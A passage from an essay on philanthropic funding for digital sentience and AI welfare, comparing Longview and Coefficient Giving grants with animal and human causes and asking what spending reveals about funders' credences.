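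| Vetted digital-sentience projects that Longview could not fund from the 2025 round | about $2.5 million |

The single animal grant went to Mercy For Animals, according to Open Philanthropy's grants database, and was about five times the size of Longview's whole backlog. Ten digital-minds grants at the top of Longview's typical range, $2 million each, would total $20 million, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. GiveWell alone spent $309 million in 2025 on programmes outside its list of top charities (GiveWell, 2026). Funding for AI welfare is almost certainly at most a tenth of the funding for either animal welfare or human causes.

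In practice, funding for digital minds already falls under catastrophic risk. Longview counts its work on digital sentience among more than 50 projects to reduce catastrophic and existential risks. One of its criteria for choosing grantees in 2026 was that ideal applicants would understand how digital minds and AI-related catastrophic risk affect each other. *Request for Proposals, Applied Work on Potential Digital Sentience and Society* (2025) appears under "AI Safety & Policy" in an opportunities listing.

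The classification affects which grants people think are worthwhile. In a forum discussion, a commenter endorsed Longview's fund for frontier AI but not its Digital Sentience Fund, which he expected to pay for miscellaneous research on consciousness and unfocused recruitment. He wanted funders to start from the very long term, when self-copying spacecraft might fill the universe with minds of some kind, and work backwards to what would make that go well. He thought broad recruitment was worth about nothing because he doubted that the recruits would ever work on that question. The fund's manager replied that he also wanted a good long-term future, but that the fund was limited to work bearing fairly directly on the wellbeing of AI systems and gave less weight to preventing an AI takeover. He thought general research and field-building were among the best ways to reach that goal. Another participant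 added that which minds people build will depend on a political decision, so the best preparation is a community with a reputation for good research.

The commenter's objection makes sense if funding is judged only by its effect on the far future. On a sentience worldview with a shorter horizon, improving the treatment of AI systems that may exist within ten years would be worth funding even without such an effect.

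### What spending shows about credences

A funder's budget doesn't reliably show its credences, because several things besides credence affect how it divides its money. If Coefficient Giving spent 40% on people and farm animals, it would not necessarily have 40% credence in the worldviews that favour them.

The size of a field limits how much a funder can usefully spend on it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had enough money for every grant that met its standards, and it funded each cause up to the point where returns fell sharply. If the animal field can use $100 million well and the digital-minds field $5 million, a funder following that rule will spend 20 times as much on animals, even if it finds both worldviews equally plausible. Small spending on AI welfare is thus weak evidence that funders doubt the case for it. Grantmakers' time is another limit. According to the CEO's letter, new organisations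 take far more of it per dollar than established ones.

The letter also gives an example of a successful early grant. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, an AI safety training programme that now takes around 100 scholars at a time and has started hosting work on digital minds. One could cite this in favour of early grants for digital minds work, but the letter describes selected successes and gives no figure for how many similar grants failed.

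Changes in spending are more informative when the funder explains them, and the reasons are often not moral. Technical AI safety's share of Coefficient Giving's budget roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025 because more capable models had made experiments more useful, and money and talent had replaced ideas as the main limits. GiveWell's share was planned at about 10% in 2018 and is a little over 10% for 2026, but GiveWell had not expected the support to continue past 2025. Coefficient Giving renewed it partly because it had revised its estimate of how GiveWell's grants compare with its own health grants, and partly because Good Ventures had more money and wanted to spend it faster.

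Withdrawals can be just as hard to interpret. Good Ventures said that its decision to leave some areas was "not reflective of the value of their work". If that is true, its spending on those areas fell to zero, or close to it, with no change in credence. Spending sets a rough lower limit on a funder's credence, but no upper limit. A funder that pays for any digital-minds research must take the possibility of digital minds somewhat seriously, or expect the research to be useful for some other reason.

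Coefficient Giving's total is also becoming harder to interpret because more of the money comes from donors other than Good Ventures. These donors provided more than $200 million of its 2025 giving, twice as much as the year before, and some of them choose a single fund. The total therefore doesn't reflect the credences of any one person or institution. Direct statements of credences would be better evidence. In 2018, Open Philanthropy considered asking interested staff to enter their credences and preferred deals in a shared spreadsheet, with a summary of the medians and main disagreements. Outsiders would learn more from a published version with a row for digital minds than from another year's grants.
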